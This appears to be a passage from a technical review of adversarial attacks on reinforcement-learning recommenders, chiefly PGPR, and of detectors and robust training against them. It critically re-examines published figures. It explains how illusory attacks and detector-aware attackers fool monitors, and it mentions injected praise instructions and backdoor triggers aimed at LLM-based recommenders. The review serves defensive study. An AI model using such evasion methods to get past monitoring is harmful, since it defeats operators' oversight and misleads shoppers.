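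The size of a shift is also a poor guide to the harm. DeepFool lowered NDCG by more than four fifths as much as JSMA did, with less than half the MMD. It may have moved many recommendations to the wrong users while keeping the overall mix similar, as in the shampoo and conditioner example. The counterfactual attack shifted the mix slightly more than DeepFool but did hardly any harm. Since fewer than 2% of PGPR's recommendations are correct even without an attack, many changes replace one wrong item with another.

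These values describe what the policy recommended, not the altered states it received. An attack can change a state greatly without changing the recommendation, so the 0.016 for l2 does not mean its altered states looked normal. Nobody appears to have published the MMD between true and altered states for PGPR.

Attacks on a few users would also be much harder to see. If an attacker alters a share a of the recommendations at random, the MMD from the original distribution shrinks in proportion to a. At 1%, the value for l1 would fall from 0.604 to about 0.006, far below the noise in batches of 500. (If the published values are squares, it would fall to 0.00006.)

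### Detectability over a whole sequence

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as the founding papers use it, does not account for the order of the recommendations. That order can reveal an attack even when each state looks ordinary. For example, a shopper's purchase of shampoo might appear in one state, disappear from the next and return in the third.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore define detectability over the whole sequence of observations and actions, with the Kullback–Leibler limit described earlier. An ideal detector would know the probability of the sequence with and without the attack. It would add up the logarithm of P_normal/P_attacked over the steps and raise an alarm when the total fell too low. If α is its rate of false alarms and β the share of attacks it misses, then

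α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ KL(P_normal ‖ P_attacked).

In an example with two starting states, the ordinary attack swaps their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. This produces a KL divergence of (1/3) ln 2, or about 0.23, per episode. A detector with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% needs a total divergence of 2.65, so it needs at least 12 episodes. Under the undetectable attack, the divergence is zero, so more episodes do not help.

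The experiments used four simulated control tasks, including CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The perfect illusory attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state, so a pole that leans left appears to lean right. It then calculates how this imaginary pole would respond to the agent's actions and shows the agent the result, so the episode looks normal even though the real pole falls.

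A second version, the ε-illusory attack, uses reinforcement learning to learn how to lower the agent's reward. Training penalises it for showing the agent a state that does not follow from the last state shown and the agent's action. The ordinary attack in the comparison also learns to lower the reward, but its only constraint is a limit on the size of each change. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that an automatic detector flagged.

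| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The ordinary and ε-illusory attacks had the same size limit of 0.2, so the size of the changes does not explain why the detector caught only the ordinary one. Avoiding detection weakened the attack slightly on CartPole but considerably on Hopper, where the perfect attack removed less than a third of the reward.

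On HalfCheetah, an operator could notice the ε-illusory attack from the absence of alarms. The detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes and none of the attacked ones. Over 200 normal episodes, an operator would expect about six false alarms, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten people short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. The participants marked 34% of the normal videos as suspicious, 32% of those with an ε-illusory attack and over 80% of those with ordinary attacks. People can see when a pole falls unnaturally, but they have no comparable sense of how a sequence of embeddings should develop, so even ordinary attacks on a recommender would have to be detected automatically.

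An illusory attack requires a good model of what should happen next, which for a shop means predicting how customers respond to recommendations. PGPR is easier to imitate because its next state follows directly from the graph and the chosen link. An attacker with the graph could therefore show the policy a consistent but imaginary walk.

A perfect illusory attack is undetectable only to someone who sees only the agent's observations and actions. An operator who logs the agent's true position could detect the imaginary walk at its first step, just as someone who saw the true state even briefly could detect the imaginary histories that Sun and colleagues generate. Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better protection of the channels that carry observations, as well as better detectors.

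Rewards can provide another independent signal. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent does not see its rewards during the attack, but a shop does see clicks and purchases. Rani and Franceschetti's detector uses such feedback. For each pair of state and action, it averages the Bellman error, the mismatch between the agent's value estimate and its target. It raises an alarm if any average exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is here an upper limit on the error in the agent's own value estimates. They prove that it detects attacks without false alarms, with high probability after a long enough time, if and only if

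Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

Φ is the smallest effect, over all pairs, that the attacker's mistakes about the system have on the value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 0.095 and Φ must exceed 0.19.

The proof covers control systems with a limited number of states, each of which the agent visits many times. A shop would have to group similar shoppers for each state to recur often enough. The guarantee also disappears as the attacker learns to predict the system accurately, because Φ then approaches 0.

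## Detecting attacks from the recommendations they cause

Cao, Wang and their colleagues built a detector that examines only the policy's actions, which in PGPR are the moves along each path, and not the state. They chose actions because each attack alters the state differently, while the resulting recommendations can be much more alike. A detector trained on the paths from one attack may therefore recognise other attacks too.

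A detector of this kind raises no alarm when an altered state doesn't change the recommendations. That suits an operator who only wants to protect shoppers, but not one who wants to know that an intruder can write to the system. PGPR can only follow links that exist, so every path under attack is a real path through the graph, and the detector has to identify unusual paths rather than impossible ones.

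### How the detector works

The detector takes a path as a sequence of embeddings, a₁ to a_T, and outputs the probability that an attack produced it. An encoder first turns the sequence into a series of short summaries. The encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and updates a summary, h, as it goes. Here h has 32 numbers. At each step, the GRU computes a candidate summary, cₜ, from the new embedding and the old summary, and mixes it with the old summary:

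hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ.

The gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the new embedding and the old summary. If one number in the old summary is 0.2, its candidate is 0.8, and its gate is 0.25, then the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A standard GRU has a second gate that controls how much of the old summary enters the candidate. Both papers compute this gate but omit it from the formula for the candidate, presumably by mistake.

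The next part, attention, gives each step a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The detector then computes the weighted sum

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_Th_T,

and a final layer converts it into a probability. Suppose a path runs from the shopper through her shampoo and the word "nourish" to a conditioner. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the result depends mostly on the summary at the conditioner, which also carries some information about the earlier steps.

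Cao and colleagues describe a different final stage, in which another GRU processes the weighted steps and the detector makes a prediction at each step. But every detection result that appears in both papers is identical to three decimal places. The results probably came from the same program, and if so, at least one of the descriptions is wrong.

The detector learns from paths labelled as clean or attacked. Wang and colleagues say in their experimental setup that the attacked paths came from the l∞ attack at ε = 0.5, but in their results they say they trained the detector on the l1 attack at ε = 0.1. The preprint contains the same contradiction. They probably used the l1 attack, since Cao and colleagues mention only that one. The choice matters little because the two attacks lead to such similar recommendations, but that similarity also means that detecting one after training on the other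 is weak evidence that the detector generalises. JSMA, DeepFool and the counterfactual attack are better tests.

The preprint's abstract calls the detector "black-box", and the journal version calls it "white-box". The detector needs the paths and their embeddings but not the policy's parameters or gradients, so "black-box" better describes its access to the recommender. The attacks it detects are white-box, which may be why the journal version uses that term.

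### What the detector caught

Precision and recall here measure the detector, not the recommender. Recall is the share of attacked paths that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The last column follows from the other two, and the papers do not report it.

| Dataset | Attack | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | l1, ε = 0.1 | 0.919 | 0.890 | 7.8% |
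| Beauty | l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.871 | 7.8% |
| Beauty | Counterfactual | 0.900 | 0.895 | 9.9% |
| Beauty | JSMA | 0.910 | 0.793 | 7.8% |
| Beauty | DeepFool | 0.915 | 0.840 | 7.8% |
| Beauty | l2, ε = 1.0 | 0.605 | 0.119 | 7.8% |
| Cellphones | l1, ε = 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.781 | 19.4% |
| Cellphones | l1, ε = 1.0 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 19.4% |
| Cellphones | l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.795 | 0.752 | 19.4% |
| Cellphones | l2, ε = 1.0 | 0.754 | 0.593 | 19.3% |
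| Clothing | l1, ε = 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.866 | 8.5% |
| Clothing | l∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.912 | 0.879 | 8.5% |
| Clothing | l2, ε = 1.0 | 0.541 | 0.099 | 8.4% |

The detector generalised on Beauty, where it caught about four fifths of the JSMA and DeepFool paths. The exception was the l2 attack, for which the detector's recall was 0.119, only slightly above the rate at which it flags clean paths.

The low recall is not necessarily a failure of the detector, because the test seems to count every path from an attacked run as attacked, including those the attack left unchanged. If the detector flags 89% of the paths that an attack changes and 7.8% of the rest, a recall of 0.119 means that the l2 attack changed only about 5% of the paths. The same calculation gives about 2% for Clothing and 68% for Cellphones. These estimates fit the harm that the l2 attack did to the recommendations, which was clear only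 on Cellphones.

Wang and colleagues say that the detector works better on attacks that cause serious disruption. The l2 results support this, but two other results do not. JSMA did more damage than DeepFool but was harder to detect. On the Beauty dataset, the detector's recall was highest for the counterfactual attack, which did hardly any damage.

Some of the test paths may also have been in the detector's training data. The detector was trained on the first 100,000 paths and tested on a random sample of the whole file, and neither paper mentions excluding the training paths from that sample. With 10,000 users and about 127.5 paths each, roughly 8% of the clean test paths would be repeats, which is too few to explain the high recall. If the file lists paths user by user, the first 100,000 cover fewer than 800 users, so most of the test paths came from users who were not in the training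 data.

### Weaker and rarer attacks

Two more sets of results on Beauty show how recall changes as the l1 attack varies. Both papers label both sets "frequency", but the values in one of them, from 0.02 to 0.3, are almost certainly attack strengths. Recall rises from 0.362 at 0.02 to 0.872 at 0.08 and 0.927 at 0.3, and the main result of 0.890 at ε = 0.1 falls between the last two. If the values from 0.02 to 0.3 were frequencies, the detector would catch 87% of attacks at a frequency of 8% but only 40% at 11.8%, which would make no sense.

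The other set does appear to concern frequency:

| Attack frequency | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 57.9% | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| 45.1% | 0.921 | 0.908 |
| 31.6% | 0.918 | 0.879 |
| 27.9% | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| 11.8% | 0.837 | 0.401 |

Wang and colleagues describe the last row as the result when 11.8% of examples are attacks, but 11.8% is probably the share of steps at which the attacker altered the state. The published precision of 0.837 again implies equal numbers of clean and attacked paths and a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. If only 11.8% of the test paths had come from an attack, the precision would have been about 0.41.

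Many of the paths that the detector "missed" may therefore have been normal, which would be a less worrying explanation for the low recall. A path has three moves, so if the attacker alters 11.8% of moves and never more than one per path, about 35% of the paths contain an altered move. A detector that caught all of these and flagged 7.8% of the others would flag 40.4% of the paths, almost exactly the reported figure. This can't be the full explanation, because it would mean the detector is better at finding one altered move than three. Many paths in PGPR's search also share their early moves, which complicates the count of altered paths.

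A detector can also accumulate evidence over time instead of judging each path separately. Rani and Franceschetti's detector averages errors in an agent's value estimates, and they prove that an adapted version still detects intermittent attacks. They also prove that the learning time an agent needs to stay secure grows in proportion to the attacker's learning time.

### How many alarms would be right

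The precision in the table depends on how many of the test paths were attacked. Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 paths from each file, which suggests equal numbers of clean and attacked paths in every test. In that case,

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision.

For the l1 attack on Beauty, this gives 0.890 × 0.081/0.919, or 7.8%. The other perturbation attacks on Beauty give the same figure, as expected if all the tests used the same detector and the same clean paths.

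Attacks on a real shop would presumably be much rarer. If an attacker altered 1 in 100 of 100,000 paths on Beauty, the detector would catch 890 of the 1,000 attacked paths and wrongly flag about 7,760 of the 99,000 clean ones. Only about 1 alarm in 10 would be right, compared with about 1 in 11 on Clothing and 1 in 26 on Cellphones. For half the alarms on Beauty to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Raising the alarm threshold would lower both the false-alarm rate and recall, and neither paper reports results at more than one threshold.

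An operator could detect attacks more accurately by judging users instead of single paths. With 127.5 paths per user on Beauty, the detector would flag an average of about 10 for a normal user and about 113 for a user under the l1 attack. If false alarms were spread evenly across users, an alarm that required more than half of a user's paths to be flagged would easily separate the two groups. But one user's paths share many of their early moves, so false alarms may cluster. In the worst case, the detector would flag nearly every path of 7.8% of normal users, and counting paths would not reduce the false alarm rate. The papers do not report errors by user, so it is unclear how well this method would work.

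### Why the counterfactual attack seemed so easy to detect

The counterfactual result on Beauty stands out because it implies a false-alarm rate of 9.9% instead of 7.8%, a difference far too large to come from rounding. This result appears only in the later paper, while the others match the 2020 paper, so Wang and colleagues probably ran this test separately and under somewhat different conditions.

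If the test had 127 clean paths for every 100 attacked ones, the false-alarm rate was still 7.8% and the recall of 0.895 is unaffected, because recall depends only on the attacked paths. If the detector was retrained or its threshold was lowered, the comparison with the l1 attack is unfair. A lower threshold alone would probably account for only a small part of the recall, but retraining on counterfactual paths could account for most of it.

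A difference between two copies of PGPR could be more serious. The later paper's scores without an attack may have come from another trained copy. If the swapped paths did too, their embeddings might differ from those in the detector's training data, and the detector might have detected the change of copy instead of the attack. Running the detector on unattacked paths from the same copy as the swapped ones would show whether this happened.

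If the test was sound, the swap may have changed most of the paths without making the recommendations much worse, since nearly all of PGPR's recommendations already fail to match a held-back purchase. The detector would then be measuring change rather than harm. But the l2 attack also did little harm on Beauty, and the detector's recall on it was only 0.119. The claim that the detector catches an almost harmless swap as often as the strongest attack therefore needs to be tested again under the same conditions.

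### Newer detectors

Some detectors for other agents trained by reinforcement learning also monitor actions. AD3, from *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), needs no examples of attacks. It learns from normal play how often each action follows another, and raises an alarm when the current episode differs too much from this pattern over a period of time. In the game Freeway, it had perfect precision and recall in 12 of 15 test set-ups. However, it is meant for attacks that last the whole episode, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it may raise many false alarms in short tasks. A PGPR path has only three moves, too few to estimate these probabilities, so the operator would have to combine many paths.

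Most recent detectors for recommenders look for fake users or manipulated product text. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of evidence. It first picks out users whose histories are unusually similar to another user's or contain an unusually large share of unpopular items. A small language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspicious history and labels the user real or fake. Training penalises the model more for missing a fake user than for labelling a real one fake.

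The tests of SemanticShield used one fake user for every 100 genuine ones, which is more realistic than equal numbers. Averaged over six attacks, it caught between 99.4% and 100% of fake users and wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 0.51% of genuine ones. Its training data included examples of all six attacks, but it also caught at least 96.7% of the fake users from two attacks it had not seen. The published detection rates are mostly multiples of one sixtieth, so each test probably involved about 60 fake users. A detector that catches all 60 could still miss up to 5% of fake users in the long run.

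The share of fake users a detector catches can depend heavily on the attack. On film ratings, DGA-MFCA, an older detector in the same comparison, caught every fake user from three of the attacks but only 10% of those from another.

*GuardAgent* deals with sellers who rewrite an item's title or description to promote it in a recommender built on a language model. Its detector is itself a language model with a list of written rules, which it improves as follows:

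1. It receives a normal text and a manipulated one and uses the rules to decide which is manipulated.
2. If it is wrong, it stores the pair together with its explanation.
3. After three mistakes, a stronger language model compares the texts and revises the rules. It tightens rules that caused false alarms and adds signs of manipulation that the detector missed.
4. To judge a new text, the detector uses the revised rules and the three most similar labelled examples.

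GuardAgent caught 88% of manipulated texts for Amazon musical instruments and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. For Yelp businesses, it caught 68% and wrongly flagged 1%. The best alternative on Amazon, a language model with similar examples but no revised rules, caught 79% and wrongly flagged 5%. A common method that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability caught no more than 2% on either dataset. GuardAgent was least effective against attacks that replace words with synonyms, because the results often read like ordinary titles.

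GuardAgent also caught every example of DrunkAgent, an attack it wasn't trained on, with almost no false alarms. This result is less impressive because the example in the paper contains rows of exclamation marks and an explicit instruction to praise the product, both much easier to spot than a synonym.

The next table compares these detectors, assuming for each that 1 case in 100 is an attack. A case is a path for PGPR, a text for GuardAgent and a user for SemanticShield.

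| Detector and data | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Beauty, l1 attack | 89% | 7.8% | 10% |
| *GuardAgent*, Amazon | 88% | 3% | 23% |
| *GuardAgent*, Yelp | 68% | 1% | 41% |
| Li and colleagues, film ratings | 100% | 0.07% | 94% |
| Li and colleagues, news | 99.4% | 0.24% | 81% |
| Li and colleagues, clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 66% |

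The share of alarms that are correct also falls when attacks are rarer. Mao and colleagues designed their attack to work with fake accounts equal to only 0.05% of users. At that rate, even if SemanticShield caught fake accounts as reliably as before, only about 42% of its alarms on film ratings and 9% on clothing would be correct.

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) proposes another text detector, P-Scanner, which searches item descriptions for triggers planted by an attacker. P-Scanner is trained on varied triggers generated by a separate language model, and the operator removes any item it flags. According to *GuardAgent*, however, existing trigger detectors concentrate on unnatural words and so may not help against fluent advertising copy.

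None of these text and profile detectors would notice the attacks on PGPR's state, which leave the product descriptions and shopping histories unchanged.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector that works well against existing attacks may fail once attackers take it into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors for image classifiers and found that an attacker who targeted them could evade all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it, but an attacker with full knowledge of it evaded it every time with changes only about 10% larger.

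Carlini and Wagner also consider FGSM and JSMA too weak for testing a detector. Four of the six attacks in the Beauty test are versions of these two. Wang and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's paper and acknowledge that many detectors are vulnerable to targeted attacks, but they did not test their own detector against an attacker who knew about it. The reported recall therefore applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

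Evading this detector might be harder than evading an image detector, because the attacker controls the state, while the detector receives only the links the policy chooses. The attacker would need to alter the state so that the policy chooses paths that look normal but are bad for the shopper. Such paths probably exist, since a path that suits one shopper may be useless to another. The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues did something similar in control tasks, though sometimes with much less damage.

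*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) did test attackers who knew the defence. Its detector also uses a GRU, and after an alarm a second network estimates the true observation. The paper reports that fooling the policy and the detector together was difficult, partly because both parts of the defence involve randomness. This is encouraging for recurrent detectors, but the paper tested a different defence, and a stronger attack might still succeed.

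Attacks on recommenders are also becoming more adaptive. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a coordinator program to direct a group of fake users and change their roles during the attack. The paper reports that this weakens typical detectors, and suggests that defences may have to deal with whole campaigns instead of isolated fake profiles. *GuardAgent* revises its rules as new examples arrive, but its tests did not include an attacker who knew those rules.

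A detector that works well in one study can fail in another. In Li and colleagues' tests on film ratings, an older detector called CBS caught 95% of fake users with 1.6% false alarms. *AlignPoison* (2026), which attacks generative recommenders with fake users, tested what appears to be the same method under the name FAP. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake users, no better than flagging users at random. The two studies used different data and recommenders, so the new attack may not be the only reason for the drop.

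Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a classifier with a detector never gives a wrong answer without raising an alarm, as long as the attacker changes the input by no more than ε. One can then build a classifier that gives the right answer, with no alarms at all, for changes of up to ε/2:

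1. Run the original system on the altered input. If there is no alarm, use its answer.
2. If there is an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one for an input that raises no alarm, and use the answer for that.

The search always succeeds because the true input lies within ε/2 of the given input and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is within ε of the true one, where every answer the system gives without an alarm is correct. The search would usually take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

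Wang and colleagues make no claim about every possible change, so Tramèr's argument does not contradict their results. It implies that if PGPR and its detector could together withstand every change of up to 0.5 per coordinate, a search given enough computing time could make PGPR withstand changes of up to 0.25 without flagging any inputs. The argument does not apply to checking the state against the operator's own records, because that check uses information besides the altered input.

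## What robust training protects against

Unlike a detector, which only raises an alarm, robust training changes the policy so that a false state does less harm, even if nobody notices the attack. The usual guarantee is that the policy's action or total reward changes little if the false state lies within a set of states around the true one, but it doesn't cover states outside that set.

### The state-adversarial decision process

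Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) added for each state s, which contains every state the attacker may show the policy in place of s. The attacker picks a state ν(s) from B(s), and the policy acts on ν(s), but the environment responds from the true state s.

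For a fixed policy, one can calculate the value under the strongest attacker much like an ordinary value function. Finding the best policy is harder. Sometimes no single policy is best in every state, and a policy that chooses partly at random may beat every deterministic policy.

The definition allows any set B(s), but the experiments use a box, in which no coordinate differs from its true value by more than ε. Swapping in part of a donor state can easily produce a state outside the box. Suppose a state has two parts, the user and the entity the walk has reached, and each part is one number instead of 100. The shopper's true state is (0.2, 0.3), the donor state is (0.9, 0.8) and ε is 0.1. The two states differ by 0.7 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, so swapping either one gives a state outside the box.

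| State shown to the policy | Largest change | Inside the box? | Made of real parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.35), a small perturbation | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| (0.2, 0.8), a swap of the second part | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.8), the whole donor state | 0.7 | No | Yes |

Both numbers in (0.2, 0.8) come from real states, but the second has moved five times as far as the box allows. Raising ε to 0.5 would bring this swap inside the box, but the larger box may also contain other shoppers' true states, and the policy would then have to treat all of those shoppers much as it treats her.

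Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an extreme example with three states and two actions. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The attacker can show the policy any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 under one. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 in both cases, because it ignores the state. A shop could protect itself in the same way by recommending the same products to everyone.

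### Training on attacked states

The simplest form of adversarial training attacks the agent while it learns, so that its experience includes false states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that this often made the agent perform very poorly. They got better results when they used attacked states only to compute a penalty during training. The table shows the average reward of three simulated robots without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

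| | Ordinary training | Half the training steps attacked | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

How well robust training protects a system may depend partly on the strength of the attacks used in training. Schott and colleagues report that their method, which adapts the strength to each state, worked better than a fixed or random strength.

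The penalty grows with the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at s and at any nearby state in B(s). Suppose the policy shows the hairbrush with probability 0.7 and the hair oil with probability 0.3 at s, but these probabilities are reversed at a nearby state. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is then 0.4. Training searches for the nearby state where this distance is largest and adjusts the policy to reduce it.

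The theory behind the penalty says that the attacker can lower the value of any state by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance within any of the sets. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 182. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.055. It gives a reason to reduce D but is a poor estimate of the damage.

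A direct calculation gives a tighter bound for PGPR, whose walk has three hops and a final reward between 0 and 1. The attack changes the outcome only if it changes at least one hop, so the expected reward of a randomly sampled walk falls by at most 3D, or 0.15 when D = 0.05. This bound does not apply to the final list of recommendations, because PGPR's beam search follows many walks at once.

For some agents, the same method also proves that no attack within ε can change a particular action. With ε = 1/255, this held for every action in Pong and Freeway but for only 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner. In Freeway, the protected agent scored 30.0 with or without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 34.0 without an attack.

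A weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. One of the five attacks relies on value estimates computed from the false state, as the FGSM attacks on PGPR do. On Walker2d, it lowered the ordinary agent's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while an attack that first learned a separate value function for the agent's actions lowered it to 914. A version of PGPR that withstood the FGSM attacks might therefore still fail against a stronger one.

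*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) replaces hand-designed attacks with an attacker that learns alongside the agent. Training the two together takes longer, and the agent may still be vulnerable to kinds of attack it was not trained against.

### Certificates from added noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate to each observation before the policy receives it. If the true state and the false one are close compared with σ, their noisy versions overlap, and the policy cannot reliably distinguish them.

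The attacker has one budget, B, for the whole episode. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the changes, so the attacker can spend most of it on a few important steps. If the noisy policy reaches a given total reward with probability p when there is no attack, it still does so under any attack within the budget with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.9, the guarantee is 61% for B = σ and 24% for B = 2σ.

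Earlier certificates covered each action separately, so one unprotected action could leave the total reward without a useful guarantee. The certificate from Kumar and colleagues allows some actions to change and holds even against an attacker who watches the agent and adapts. They tested it on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and Mountain Car. On Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed average reward under any attack was higher than the reward undefended agents actually got under one particular attack. But the main Pong test ended after one point, or about 100 steps, and the guarantees did not scale to a full game. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed computing the lower bound on the average reward directly by optimisation.

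A walk in PGPR is short enough for such a guarantee, but the attacks are very large. If the l∞ attack changes each of three states by a length of 10, its budget is √300, or about 17.3. Keeping a 90% success rate from falling below 50% would require noise with σ of about 13.5. Swapping three embeddings moves the state by only about 2.4, by the earlier estimate for embeddings of length 1, so this noise would hide nearly all the difference between shoppers.

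Adding enough noise to protect against even a single swap can also give real shoppers unsuitable recommendations. For a distance of 2.4, σ would have to be about 1.9. Suppose the noisy policy shows our shopper a hairbrush 90% of the time. It is still guaranteed to show one at least 50% of the time when an attacker replaces her state with that of a man who has just bought a razor. The policy receives the same input when the man himself visits the shop, so he also gets a hairbrush at least half the time.

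Noise can also make an agent worse without making it much safer. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that earlier smoothed agents earned much less than ordinary ones without an attack and were hardly more robust under one. Their own agent for games, S-DQN, first passes the noisy state through a network that learns to remove noise. It then tries many noisy copies of the state and takes the action that wins most often. If the two most frequent actions win shares q₁ and q₂ of the copies, no change shorter than

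(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can alter the choice. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 1.28σ, but 0.4 and 0.3 give only 0.14σ. PGPR has up to 250 possible moves, so close contests may be common and the protected radius small.

Sun, Gao and Weng also showed that ordinary attacks can make smoothed agents look more robust than they are. In Freeway, an ordinary PGD attack lowered S-DQN's score from 34.0 to 32.0, while an attack that accounted for the smoothing noise lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the score was 17,740 under the ordinary attack and 0 under the other. A correct certificate still holds against stronger attacks invented later, but only for changes within its radius.

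### Estimating the true state behind a suspect one

An agent can also allow for the possibility that the state it sees is false. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, measure how much reward it loses to the attack. "Counterfactual" here refers to what the agent would have achieved if it had seen the true state. It has nothing to do with swapping parts of a state. The error is

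V(s_o) − U(b),

where s_o is the observed state and V(s_o) is the expected total reward if there is no attacker and s_o is therefore true. The belief b gives each possible true state a probability, and U(b) is the expected total reward under attack given that belief.

The better of their two methods, A3B, forms the belief as follows:

1. It takes states within ε of the observed one as candidates for the true state.
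2. For each candidate, it uses 50 steps of PGD to estimate the attack that would change the policy's action probabilities most.
3. It divides the change that the observed state would cause by the change from that strongest attack. A low score means that an attacker who started from this candidate would probably have shown the agent something else.
4. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to e raised to its score.

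Suppose the policy would show the hair oil, which earns 0.3 if the observed state is true. In the first of two candidate states, which has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.71, the oil would earn nothing. In the second, which has a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.29, it would earn 0.2. The oil's expected reward is therefore 0.06, and the error at this step is 0.24. Training subtracts λ times the accumulated error from its estimate of an action's value. Based on this step alone, training would favor an alternative that earns 0.2 in the observed state and both candidates if λ were above about 0.4.

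The next table compares A3B with PPO, a standard training method. PA-AD is an attack that learns to do long-term damage.

| | PPO, no attack | PPO, PA-AD | A3B, no attack | A3B, PGD | A3B, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 | 167 | 3,766 | 3,465 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 427 | 5,341 | 5,292 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | −388 | 5,538 | 5,110 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,620 | −121 | 5,580 | 4,418 | 3,205 |

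Without an attack, A3B's reward was at most 9% below PPO's, and under PA-AD it was far higher. A rival method, Protected, did better under PA-AD on every robot here except HalfCheetah, but it needs as many as 800 complete episodes against the attacker to adapt. Belaire and colleagues reject this for self-driving cars, which could crash before they adapt. Their objection is weaker for recommenders, because a large shop could probably tolerate several hundred bad visits.

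A3B considers only candidate states within ε of the observed state. In the two-number example, an agent that sees (0.2, 0.8) with ε = 0.1 therefore excludes the true state, (0.2, 0.3). The other methods have the same limit when they protect only a small region. In games, SHIFT got past existing defences with realistic images that changed the meaning of the scene.

### The cost in responsiveness

Robustness need not make recommendations worse if the protected sets are small enough. Sets of equal radius around two shoppers' states stay separate as long as the radius is less than half the distance between the states. The policy can then recommend consistently within each set and differently between them. If the sets overlap, a state in the overlap must get nearly the same recommendations as both centres, so the two shoppers can no longer get very different ones. No radius solves the problem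 of whole-state swaps, because the false state is another shopper's true state.

Real states can be very close together in a recommender that averages recent clicks. Suppose a shopper has clicked on 20 hair products and now wants garden tools, whose embeddings lie at a distance of 1 from her average. By the averaging formula given earlier, k new clicks move her state by k/(20 + k). If the policy keeps its recommendations steady within a distance of 0.1, she needs three clicks on garden tools before it can change them. With a distance of 0.5, she needs 21.

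Research outside recommendation supports the concern. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that classifiers robust to small perturbations could fail to change their output when the correct answer changed. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

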